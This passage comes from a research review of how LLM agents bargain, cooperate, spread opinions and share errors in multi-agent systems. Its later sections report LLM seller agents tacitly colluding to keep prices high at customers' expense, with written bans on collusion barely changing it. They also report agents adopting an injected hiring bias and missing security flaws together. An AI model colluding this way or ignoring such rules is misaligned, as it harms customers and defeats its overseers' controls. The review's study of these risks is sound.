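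The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher reward. Qwen negotiated with GPT-4.1, making eight attempts at each combination of product and price limits. Training made the actions in attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. It also penalized large departures from the model the first stage produced.

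The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 when a profitable deal was possible. The surplus shares include only negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Stage | 8B buyer: deals | 8B buyer: surplus share | 14B seller: deals | 14B seller: surplus share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 53.5% | 22.4% | 97.3% | 39.4% |
| After imitation | 69.8% | 40.8% | 49.3% | 51–68% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.8% | 20.4% | 99.0% | 40.2% |

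Imitation made both models tougher. The 14B seller took a larger share but lost about half of its deals. The 8B buyer had been so weak that it gained both a larger share and more deals. Both models also got larger shares from o3-mini, which neither had faced in training, so the new style carried over to another opponent. In negotiations where the 8B buyer's price limit was in the lowest fifth, its share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%.

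Reinforcement learning then undid most of this. The 14B seller went back to closing almost every deal, and both models' shares returned to roughly their original levels. The 8B seller also accepted losses more often. In negotiations with o3-mini where no profitable deal existed, it made a losing deal 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. A model could earn up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers, and up to 1 more for its surplus share. It earned no surplus reward for walking away or for making a deal at a loss, so a seller with a cost of 40 got the same surplus reward for accepting 38 as for refusing it. The model therefore had a reason to close deals but not to avoid bad ones.

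This explains the losing deals better than it explains the smaller shares, because a larger share of a profitable deal did earn a higher reward. Yet the 8B buyer's average share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero, fell from 28% after imitation to 14% after reinforcement learning. The consistency score may have contributed. It penalized a model for accepting a worse offer than one it had already rejected, and a model that accepts the first offer never incurs that penalty.

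The 14B seller did better when it closed deals readily. With failed negotiations counted as zero, it averaged 38% of the surplus before training, at most 34% after imitation and 40% after reinforcement learning. When it was more selective, it did well in the deals it reached but lost too many others.

The same starting model became a selective bargainer and then an eager one, so its original training had not fixed its style. A model can also learn to bargain from another provider's model, which is one way models from different companies could become more alike. But the experiment used only one teacher, so we can't tell whether Qwen learned DeepSeek's particular style or just became better at bargaining. Training Qwen to imitate a second teacher with different habits would help answer this.

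### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows which part of a provider's training produces the differences between commercial models. Providers use different data, model sizes and training methods, and often change several of these at once, so comparing Claude with Gemini can't separate the effects of these factors.

A better experiment would start with a single base model, one that has only learned to predict text. Researchers would train copies of it further in different ways. One copy might learn from human ratings, another from written principles, a third from math and programming problems, and others from the bargaining transcripts of two different teachers. All the copies would then play the same games against the same fixed opponents, in several languages and at several payoff scales.

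The researchers would also have to repeat each kind of training several times with different random choices. If copies with the same training differed as much as copies with different training, a signature could be partly an accident of one training run. If the kind of training made a consistent difference, they could repeat the experiment with a second base model. Finding that copies mostly resembled others with the same later training would suggest that the signature came from that training, while a closer resemblance among copies of the same base model would suggest that it came from what the model had learned earlier.

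## Can tests of single models predict what a mixed group will do?

Tests of single models can predict what a mixed group will do if they record how each model responds to the situations it will face in the group, including the other agents' moves. Averages such as a cooperation rate or a self-play score are much less useful. Even good measurements usually predict only how often each outcome will occur, because the same group can reach different outcomes from run to run.

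The alternative is to test every combination. Ten models form 45 pairs, or 90 pairings if it matters which model sells and which buys. At 150 negotiations per pairing, testing all 90 takes 13,500 negotiations, and replacing one model with a new version makes 18 of the 90 results out of date. Larger groups require even more tests, since ten models can form about 2,000 groups of five if a model can appear more than once.

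### When profiles are enough

Signatures save most of this work if each model, in a given role, shifts the result by the same amount whichever model it faces. Suppose a buyer gets 40% of the surplus from seller A and 55% from seller B, and a second buyer gets 50% from seller A. If seller B always concedes 15 points more than seller A, the second buyer should get 65% from seller B. If the second buyer gets 45% instead, the result depends on the pairing, and someone has to test that pair. In the supply game, the results for the three flagship models were within 3 points of what they would be if each model's effect were constant.

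This problem may not show up in payoffs. In the earlier Nash demand example, both providers' models scored perfectly in self-play, but some deals between them failed. Anyone who had recorded their demands could have predicted the failures without testing the pairs.

### Do models cooperate with their own kind?

A model's behavior may also depend on what it believes about the other player. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analyzed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Some models cooperated more with copies of themselves because they expected a copy to make the same decision. They cooperated just as much with a stranger when they believed it would decide as they did.

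In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score between 0% and 100% for their similarity to the other player before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They collected ten decisions from each model at each score. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

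A short calculation shows why a selfish player might do this. If both players plan to cooperate and one considers defecting, it can treat the score b as the probability that the other will defect too. With the usual payoffs, it then expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b points from defecting, which is less than the 3 points from cooperating whenever b is above 0.5. The threshold is the same for the payoffs that Kundu and colleagues used.

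Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because a player's own choice is evidence of what a similar player will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't cause the other player to do anything. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, and it defected even at a score of 100%. Better reasoning may therefore not remove this difference, although Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models were more favorable to the evidential view.

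The models often relied on the similarity score when they shouldn't have. When the prompt said the score was based on random coin tosses or die rolls, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored it, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. Claude's cooperation kept rising with the score when the prompt named a source for it, but when the score was unexplained, cooperation peaked at 70% at a score of 80% and fell to zero above that.

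Whether models cooperated could depend on how researchers measured their similarity. Five models played one another using similarity scores based on their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. When the score was the rate at which two models gave the same answer, the pairs achieved about 2% of the possible gain from cooperating. When each model instead judged the other's answers and explanations, they achieved 62%. The models and the game were the same, so a forecast has to take into account what the agents will be told about each other.

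Za and colleagues also tried to predict behavior directly, using a model's decisions in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to forecast its other decisions. The average R² was 0.51, and the highest was 0.70. R² is the fraction by which a forecast reduces squared error compared with always guessing the average. If cooperation rates typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points, a forecast with an R² of 0.51 typically misses by 14 points, and one with an R² of 0.70 misses by 11.

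This is useful for such a short test, but it leaves large errors. The models also responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. A firm that calibrates with one prompt and later changes its instructions could therefore mispredict how the models will behave, even if the change seems harmless.

### Does it pay to know the opponent?

If models have lasting signatures, a firm might choose a different model for each opponent. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with ten open models from four families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair played 300 single rounds of each of five games.

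The researchers calculated seven disposition scores from the models' moves. In Chicken, where the worst result comes when both players dare, they scored how often a model dared. In Stag Hunt, where the stag pays more than the hare only if both players choose it, they scored how often a model chose the stag and how often both players did. In Cournot, two firms choose how much to produce, and higher output lowers the market price. The researchers scored how close a model's output was to the level that maximizes joint profit, and how much more it produced than its opponent. In the sealed-bid auctions, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best bid is the item's true value. They scored how high a model bid and how close its bids were to that value.

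Two combined measures, which the researchers interpret as competitiveness and trust, accounted for 69% of the variation in these scores. Models from the same family could still behave very differently. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of Chicken rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did.

Some of these scores depend on the opponent as well as the model. A model can coordinate on the stag only if its opponent also chooses it, and it can produce more than its opponent because the opponent produces little. A model could therefore get a different score in a different pool without changing its behavior.

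None of the selection methods used the disposition scores, so the study doesn't show whether knowing them pays. It did test whether knowing the opponent's identity pays. One method looked up which model had done best against that opponent in earlier games. The others had to learn from results without knowing whom they faced. The best of these was Thompson sampling, which keeps an uncertain estimate of each model's average result, draws a random value from each estimate, and plays the model with the highest draw. The table shows net gain, which gives equal weight to a model's result in the game and its low cost, on a scale from 0 to 100:

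| Game | Best single model | Lookup by known opponent | Thompson sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chicken | 91.9 | 92.8 | 85.1 |
| Colonel Blotto | 75.1 | 73.0 | 71.2 |
| Cournot | 72.6 | 80.7 | 47.7 |
| Stag Hunt | 90.9 | 92.2 | 76.1 |
| Auction | 85.8 | 86.7 | 74.8 |

Knowing the opponent clearly helped only in Cournot, and the net gain reported there is doubtful. The study gives the lookup method a game result of 43.0 in Cournot, so even if its models had cost nothing, its net gain could have been at most (43.0 + 100)/2 = 71.5, slightly below the best single model. Either the reported net gain is too high or the game result is too low. The lookup method also scored below the best single model in Colonel Blotto, although it could have picked that model every time, which suggests that the two did not play under identical conditions.

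Thompson sampling did worse than the best single model in every game. One reason may be that it had only 300 rounds against each opponent, enough to try each of ten models 30 times. Mammadli and colleagues found that more data kept revealing differences between models until about 150 runs per matchup. A firm that meets an unfamiliar opponent a few times will usually do better by picking a model that does well against most opponents than by trying to learn the best match from its own results.

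A short history of an opponent's play may be more useful for predicting its next move than knowing its underlying model. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) trained a predictor on games between 13 frontier models and tested it on 91 student-built agents from a competition. These agents all used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, but with different prompts and rules, so knowing an agent's underlying model would have revealed little about how it differed from the rest.

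The predictor combined the state of the game, the conversation and up to 16 earlier games by the same agent. The researchers also had a small language model read the conversation and predict the agent's decision, then gave the predictor that model's internal signals instead of its answer. With 16 earlier games, adding these signals reduced errors in predicting bargaining offers by 14%. It also raised the chance that the predictor ranked a randomly chosen accepted offer above a rejected one by about 4 percentage points.

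The full predictor did better than a large language model asked directly for a forecast. It had the advantage of seeing the opponent's latest offer before each prediction. To forecast a whole negotiation in advance, Shapira and colleagues would also have to predict every offer along the way, and an early mistake could change everything after it.

### From one agent to a thousand

The best example of predicting a group from individual tests comes from a much simpler setting. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running Mistral 7B. They had a few agents start by sharing a political post. They then told each of the other agents how many of the accounts it followed supported the post and asked whether it would share it. If an agent declined, they asked it again only when more of the accounts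 it followed had shared the post.

Mistral shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. Many theories of how behavior spreads would treat these two cases alike, because the fraction of contacts who had shared is 20% in both.

Baumann and Starnini therefore measured the response separately for each number of contacts and each number of sharers, with 200 queries per combination. They then calculated the chance that an agent would eventually share. For example, if an agent shares 10% of the time after one contact has shared and 20% of the time after a second has, its total chance of sharing is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. Adding up these chances across a network predicted how far posts spread in the full simulations, and how many agents had to start sharing before a post took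 off.

Less detailed measurements led to wrong predictions, with errors in both directions. One prediction averaged the response over every number of contacts that occurred in the network. In one type of network, only 11% of agents had ten or more contacts, but contact counts of ten or more made up 94% of the weight in the average. Agents with many contacts share a post when a smaller fraction of those contacts have shared it, so the prediction overestimated how easily posts spread.

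For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, the same method predicted too little spread. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it 82% of the time, while the averaged response implied 45%. The post spread from a starting group of 1.6% of the network to about 73%, a cascade the averaged response did not predict.

Small errors in estimating how a single agent responds matter most near the point where a post takes off. If each new sharer leads to 0.5 further sharers on average, one extra sharer eventually adds 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 sharers. If each leads to 0.9, one extra sharer adds 10. Near that point, a slightly wrong estimate can change the forecast from a small cascade to one that covers most of the network.

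The simple setup helps explain why the detailed prediction succeeded. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurement covered everything they could respond to. Even so, it took about two million queries per post. The agents also all used the same model and prompt. Baumann and Starnini suggest that predicting a mixed population would require measuring each model's response separately, but they did not test such a population.

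### A mixed group of 64

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, did test a mixed population, using a formula from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains the behavior of large systems through their many interacting parts. Each agent holds one of two opinions, which count as +1 and −1, and exchanges messages with agents that the prompt labels friendly or unfriendly. The chance that its next opinion is +1 is

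1 / (1 + e^−h), where h = a·F + b·U + g.

F and U are the sums of the friendly and unfriendly contacts' opinions, a and b are the weights the agent gives them, and g is the agent's own leaning. Suppose an agent leans against a statement with g = −1 and three friendly contacts support it. If a = 0.5, then h = 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and the agent will support the statement about 62% of the time.

The researchers estimated the weights from group discussions of some questions and tested the formula on other questions. In a group of 32 GPT-5.6-sol agents and 32 DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents, it predicted the next round's opinions with 81.9% accuracy for political statements and 80.0% for math problems. These figures average the accuracy for agents that changed their minds and the accuracy for those that didn't, so always predicting no change would score 50%. Given only the initial opinions, the formula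 predicted later rounds less accurately, at 70.4% for political statements and 67.4% for math problems.

The formula worked about equally well for both models, which is good evidence that a mixed group can follow a fairly simple rule. But its weights came from watching groups interact, so the formula doesn't predict group behavior from tests of single models. Each agent also chose between only two opinions, whereas a negotiator can make many offers.

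The study also shows that the outcome of a single discussion is harder to predict than the pattern across many. In its main experiments, groups of 32 agents running the same model repeated each discussion four times with the same personas, question and connections. The repeats often ended differently. For example, one might keep its original majority while another reversed it. The formula was better at predicting how common each kind of outcome was across many groups, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for math and 5 for politics.

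### Small changes and five-member committees

A group can be unpredictable even if chance plays no part. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents debate policy cases for 20 rounds and choose one of three options. They removed all randomness from the software, so running the same text twice gave exactly the same debate.

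They then prepared 20 versions of each of 12 cases, some with slightly different wording and others with only different formatting, but all with the same facts and options. The committees' debates about versions of the same case diverged over the rounds, and the final decision often changed. When the agents judged each case once without discussing it, their decisions were often less sensitive to the wording, so discussion tended to amplify small differences.

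Commercial models accessed over the internet added another problem. Even at temperature 0, identical prompts led to different debates. For one case, the researchers compared committees with and without assigned roles and with one or several models. The table shows how much the average distance between repeated debates grew from round 3 to round 20, calculated from the published growth rates:

| Committee | Without roles | With roles |
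|---|---:|---:|
| One model | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Several models | 5.0 times | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles made the single-model committee less stable but the mixed committee more stable. Someone who had tested roles and mixed models separately would have expected the combination to be the least stable. Shimao and colleagues reduced the drift in all four cases where they gave agents access to fewer past arguments, which suggests that repeatedly reacting to old arguments helps small differences grow.

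These results are compatible with the accurate forecasts for social networks. Baumann and Starnini averaged 100 cascades among 1,000 agents without memory, so many chance variations cancelled out. A committee has five members who keep responding to one another's arguments, and a user normally sees only one debate. A forecast that a committee will approve a proposal in 70% of debates could be accurate, but the committee could still reject the proposal in the debate the user sees.

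### Who persuades whom?

How much one model influences another also depends on which two are paired, though not entirely. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues asked seven open models to classify short texts, for example as sarcastic or not. When two models disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation and could reconsider. The influence score measures how far this shifted its answers, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete change).

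Models that answered consistently when working alone did not reliably keep their answers when listening to another model. On the sarcasm task, Gemma 27B alone gave the same answer all ten times for about 98% of the texts, but it was easily influenced as the listener, with an average influence score of 0.89. GPT-OSS 20B changed its answer on 58% of the texts when working alone, but it was the hardest to influence, with a score of 0.28. Across the larger models and all three tasks, more consistent models tended to be easier to persuade.

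Testing a model with its own copy could also mislead. GPT-OSS was 17% to 79% less easily influenced by other models than by its own copy, depending on the task, while Llama 70B was 13% to 27% more easily influenced by other models. Such tests would therefore overstate how easily GPT-OSS can be persuaded in a mixed group and understate it for Llama.

Laustsen and colleagues conclude that researchers have to test models in the combinations they will work in. But in their results, differences between listeners were almost twice as large as differences between speakers, and each listener responded fairly similarly to most of the other models. Researchers might therefore be able to test a listener with two or three models and predict its response to the rest reasonably well, without testing every combination.

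*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, four with one model each and one with a mixture, and gave the agents the same roles and starting conditions. The results ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population, and agents behaved differently in the mixed town than in the town where every agent ran their model. But the study appears to have run each town only once, and the agents had access to the internet and live news, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the mixture and how much from chance.

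### What to measure before making a forecast

For a group of bargaining agents, the first step is to record each model's responses in both roles. Useful measures include how often it accepts an offer of a given size, how much it concedes after a refusal, and how both change as a deadline approaches. The tests should match the real system's prompt, language and currency, and what its agents know about one another. Researchers can then vary these conditions one at a time to find out which matter.

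The next step is to check whether the result of a pairing can be predicted from the separate effects of its seller and buyer. With ten models, one could test each seller with three different buyers, which covers 30 of the 90 pairings, and use the results to predict the other 60. Testing ten of those 60 would check the predictions. At 150 negotiations per pairing, the 40 tested pairings would take 6,000 negotiations, compared with 13,500 for all 90. If the predictions hold, an updated model might need only six new pairings, three as seller and three as buyer. If they fail, the largest errors show which pairs need their own tests.

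Groups of three or more need trial runs of the whole system as well, because tests of pairs don't show how an argument spreads or how agents react to a majority. The trials should include several wordings of the same task and many repeats of each. If 70 of 100 independent trials end in a deal, the true rate is probably between about 60% and 80%. That is precise enough to compare designs that differ greatly, but distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 75% one would take more than a thousand trials of each design.

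## Would many-agent systems be safer if all models behaved alike?

Many-agent systems would probably not be safer if all models behaved alike. Groups of agents would be easier to predict, and nobody would get a worse deal for having a weaker negotiator, but the agents would also make the same mistakes at the same time. Models from different providers already share many mistakes even though they bargain differently, so using several providers removes only part of this risk.

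### Why shared errors do not cancel

Suppose n agents each estimate what a house is worth, and a buyer relies on the average. If each agent's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is

v × [(1 − r)/n + r].

To see why, square the sum of the n errors. This gives n terms that multiply an agent's error by itself, each worth v on average, and n(n − 1) terms that multiply two different agents' errors, each worth r·v. Adding them up and dividing by n² gives the formula. The first part shrinks as the group grows, but the second doesn't. The table shows the variance of the average as a percentage of a single agent's:

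| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 20 | 5% | 33.5% | 62% |
| 100 | 1% | 30.7% | 60.4% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 60% |

With a correlation of 0.3, even a million agents are no better than three or four independent ones.

### Do stronger models trade more alike?

In September 2026, Ross, So and colleagues measured this correlation for models trading a financial asset (*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*). They first split each trade into two parts. The corrective part is the model's usual response to the gap between the asset's true value and its price. The residual is everything else, such as a response to recent price movements or analysts' opinions. For example, if a model typically buys 24 units when the gap is $20 but buys 30 this time, the residual is 6.

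Seven models responded to the same 64 scenarios, five times each. The researchers averaged each model's five responses and correlated the residuals for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher average capability had more strongly correlated residuals, while sharing a provider made no reliable difference. A single model's residuals had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce this below 0.010.

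The result for providers is weak. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four providers, so any seven of them include only three same-provider pairs. The evidence on capability is better, but each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the result looks more certain than it is. Residuals can also correlate without a shared mistake, since two good traders might both respond sensibly to the same analyst. A weak model that answers erratically will have residuals that don't correlate with any other model's.

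Whether the similarity does any harm depends on the information the models receive. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. When the models had accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the models made up more of the market. The researchers then added eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only language models, prices were five to seven times further from the true value than in markets with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

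The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the failure came partly from following bad instructions. Each market contained only one language model, so the simulations don't show whether a mixture of models would have done better.

The paper's theory suggests that mixing model families would help up to a point. Suppose 30% of the residual variance comes from habits that models in one family share, 20% from information that every agent sees, and 50% from noise specific to each agent. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.2. In a large population divided equally among k families, the variance of the average approaches 20% + 30%/k of a single agent's variance. That is 50% with one family, 35% with two and 26% with five. Adding families can't bring it below 20%, because agents in every family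 still see the same shared information.

### Mixed groups keep some of the same blind spots

Software engineers have long faced a similar problem when they have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote on each answer. Voting works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions from different models raised the share of fully correct programs from 88% to 91%. This was only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when all the versions came from one model.

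In October 2026, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues reported less encouraging results for agents that talk to each other. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, they studied groups of agents that wrote code, screened job applicants or reviewed scientific papers over five rounds. In most settings, the variance of the agents' scores fell by about half or more. Their average scores also tended to move toward one end of the scale and then stop changing.

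Reviewers should agree more as a program improves, so growing agreement isn't always a bad sign. In the coding task, revisions reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to 50%. But some flaws, including one that lets attackers redirect users to another website, became more common in code that the reviewers rated as ready to use. Several of the same flaws increased for different models. The researchers then had each of three models review code written by each of the others, but the blind spots remained.

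Mixing models didn't protect the hiring panels either. The researchers told one of four evaluators to favor applicants who fit ethnic or gender stereotypes, and withdrew the instruction after two rounds. The other evaluators picked up the bias and kept it, even when all four were different models.

These results show that the risks persist in mixed groups, though mixing models could still reduce them somewhat. How the models are combined probably matters too. Nogueira and colleagues' programs never influenced one another before the vote, whereas the agents in the other study could talk each other out of a correct answer.

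Some kinds of difference between models predict fewer shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similar the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions were by compressing the texts together, because texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed. After they corrected for how often each character appeared, the average shared-error score was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar.

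Differences in the *meaning* of the open-ended answers had almost no relation to shared errors, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. Two models that express different opinions may therefore still fail on the same questions. The compression measure predicted shared errors only modestly, but better than comparing what the models said.

All such measurements depend on what counts as chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that the usual baseline treats every question as equally hard. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the questions correctly. If they were independent, we would expect them to match, with both right or both wrong, 68% of the time. But suppose half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and on the other half each is right 60% of the time, independently. They will then match 76% of the time, even though the only weakness they share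 is finding the same questions hard. Tieman and Markou partly address this problem by using the other models to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers are.

### How can models with different signatures fail together?

A strategic signature is usually a difference in how a model typically behaves, while correlation measures whether models depart from their typical behavior at the same time. Suppose one buyer offers 50, 54 and 47 for three objects, and another offers 60, 64 and 57. The second buyer has a clear signature, always offering 10 more, but the two buyers' offers have a correlation of 1. If both relied on the same outdated price guide, both would overpay for the same objects.

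The trading study shows both patterns. For each dollar of gap between value and price, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite bought about 1.51 units and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 1.15. This difference in aggressiveness is part of the corrective component, so it doesn't lower the correlation between residuals. Similarity also varies by task. Affonso found that models converged in competitive games but not in how much they cooperated.

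### Can sellers collude without talking?

Cooperation between agents can harm everyone else. If two sellers both keep their prices high, they earn more at their customers' expense, and they can do this without exchanging a message. The usual test for language models is a repeated pricing game, which Lee (2026) describes in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. In its two-seller version, a duopoly, both sellers have a unit cost of 1. They set their prices at the same time in each round and then see what the other charged. A seller with price p has a weight of

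w = e^((2 − p)/0.25),

and buying nothing has a weight of 1. Each seller's share of the customers is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, so cutting a price by 0.25 multiplies the seller's weight by about 2.7. These are the profits per round for three pairs of prices:

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
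| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The first row is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the second is what a monopoly would charge. The third shows the temptation to undercut, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If undercutting would end the high prices permanently, a seller with a discount factor above about 0.4 does better by keeping its price high. A less patient seller does better by undercutting, and a rival who expects this has little reason to keep its own price high.

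*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which differences between sellers prevent high prices. Two patient agents based on DeepSeek-R1 settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when one agent was patient and the other cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data on past prices. But it was still 21% when a 32-billion-parameter model was paired with a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, so the difference in capability did not protect customers.

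Using models from different providers doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), models ran two firms and chose how much of two products each would make. The firms could collude by each taking over one product. On a scale from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), pairs using the same model averaged 2.98 and pairs from different providers averaged 3.22, a difference that could easily be chance. A written ban on collusion in the prompt barely changed the overall average, from 3.10 to 3.02. Automatic warnings and fines reduced it to 1.82. The fines targeted some of the same market patterns that the scale measures, so they may have had less effect on other ways of colluding.

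### One model raises the price and another collects

Lee's own experiment, published in October 2026, used four sellers instead of two. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest from its provider. Reasoning was off or at its minimum. Each combination of models played 20 markets of 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

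In the table, a profit score of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. The customer score measures how well off customers are, from 0 under a monopoly to 1 under competition. A market counts as stable if prices had almost stopped changing by the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit score | Customer score | Stable markets out of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 | 19 |
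| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.91 | 2 |
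| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 5 |

A low profit score can come from overpricing as well as competition. GPT's prices usually drifted above the monopoly level, which drove customers away and left both sides worse off.

Opening prices are among the clearest strategic signatures in these experiments. Gemini and Claude were each sellers 220 times, and Gemini always opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude at exactly 2.50. Both then lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped responding to rivals. Because Gemini started and stopped at the highest prices, markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices. For example, the profit score was 0.73 when two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, compared with an average of 0.48 for markets where all the sellers were Gemini or all were DeepSeek.

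DeepSeek collected more of the gain than Gemini. In that pairing, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, which gave DeepSeek a profit score of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut Gemini, Gemini cut its price in the next round only 22% of the time, so DeepSeek could keep its advantage. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee writes that the same order appears when all four compete, but Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek in that market.

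Mixed markets as a whole were not reliably less collusive than single-model markets. The market with one seller of each model was much better for customers, but we can't tell whether diversity was the reason, because that market also had only one Gemini seller to hold prices up and one GPT seller whose price kept moving. A market with one Gemini, one Claude and two DeepSeek sellers would help separate these explanations.

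### Would users all choose the same model?

Even if many different models are available, users might all pick the best one. Researchers can study this as a game between two users, in which each user's only move is to choose a model and the payoff is what it earns against the other user's model. In equilibrium, neither user would gain by switching.

In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) had 13 models from 2024 and early 2025, all now outdated, play more than 80,000 games of bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion. They then looked for equilibria in users' choice of model, counting only those in which each user picks one model for certain. They found four, and each paired two different models. In one bargaining equilibrium, for example, the first player picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Pairs using the same model were neither more nor less efficient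 or fair than other pairs.

This is less diversity than it seems. Two of the four equilibria pair models from the same provider. If every seller faces the same choice, all sellers could end up with one model and all buyers with another. All buyers would then share every weakness of a single model.

The same reasoning applies to the newer flagships in the supply game. Every buyer would choose Qwen3-Max, and sellers facing it would choose GPT-5.2, narrowly ahead of Gemini-3-Pro. A thousand buyers and a thousand sellers could therefore end up using just two models.

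*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) also analyzed the choice of model as a game, using nine older model variants and some simpler programs. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o best balanced total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A program that bargained rigidly exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. If many users chose one of those models, others could profit by switching to a tougher bargainer, which would limit how uniform the market became.

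Users have less reason to consider the risk to everyone else. Suppose two banks can use a model that misjudges 5% of loans or another that misjudges 6%. If both use the better model and it gives them the same answers, they both misjudge the same loan 5% of the time. If one switches and the two models' errors are independent, the rate of shared mistakes falls to 0.3%. The bank that switches makes more mistakes, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the financial system. Real models' errors are correlated, so the benefit would be smaller, but each bank would still prefer the better model.

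### Which differences are worth having?

The answer depends on what the agents do together. A panel that checks code for security flaws needs members that miss different flaws, but differences in how hard they bargain don't help. When buyers and sellers negotiate a price, conflicting expectations can prevent a deal, and differences in skill shift money toward users with stronger agents. When sellers compete, their failure to coordinate can benefit customers.

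Requiring agents to come from several providers could therefore make the group harder to forecast without making the models less likely to fail together. It would be better to measure how often the models fail together on the actual task. The agents should also get their information from different sources where possible, because even very different models can fail together when they all read the same false report.

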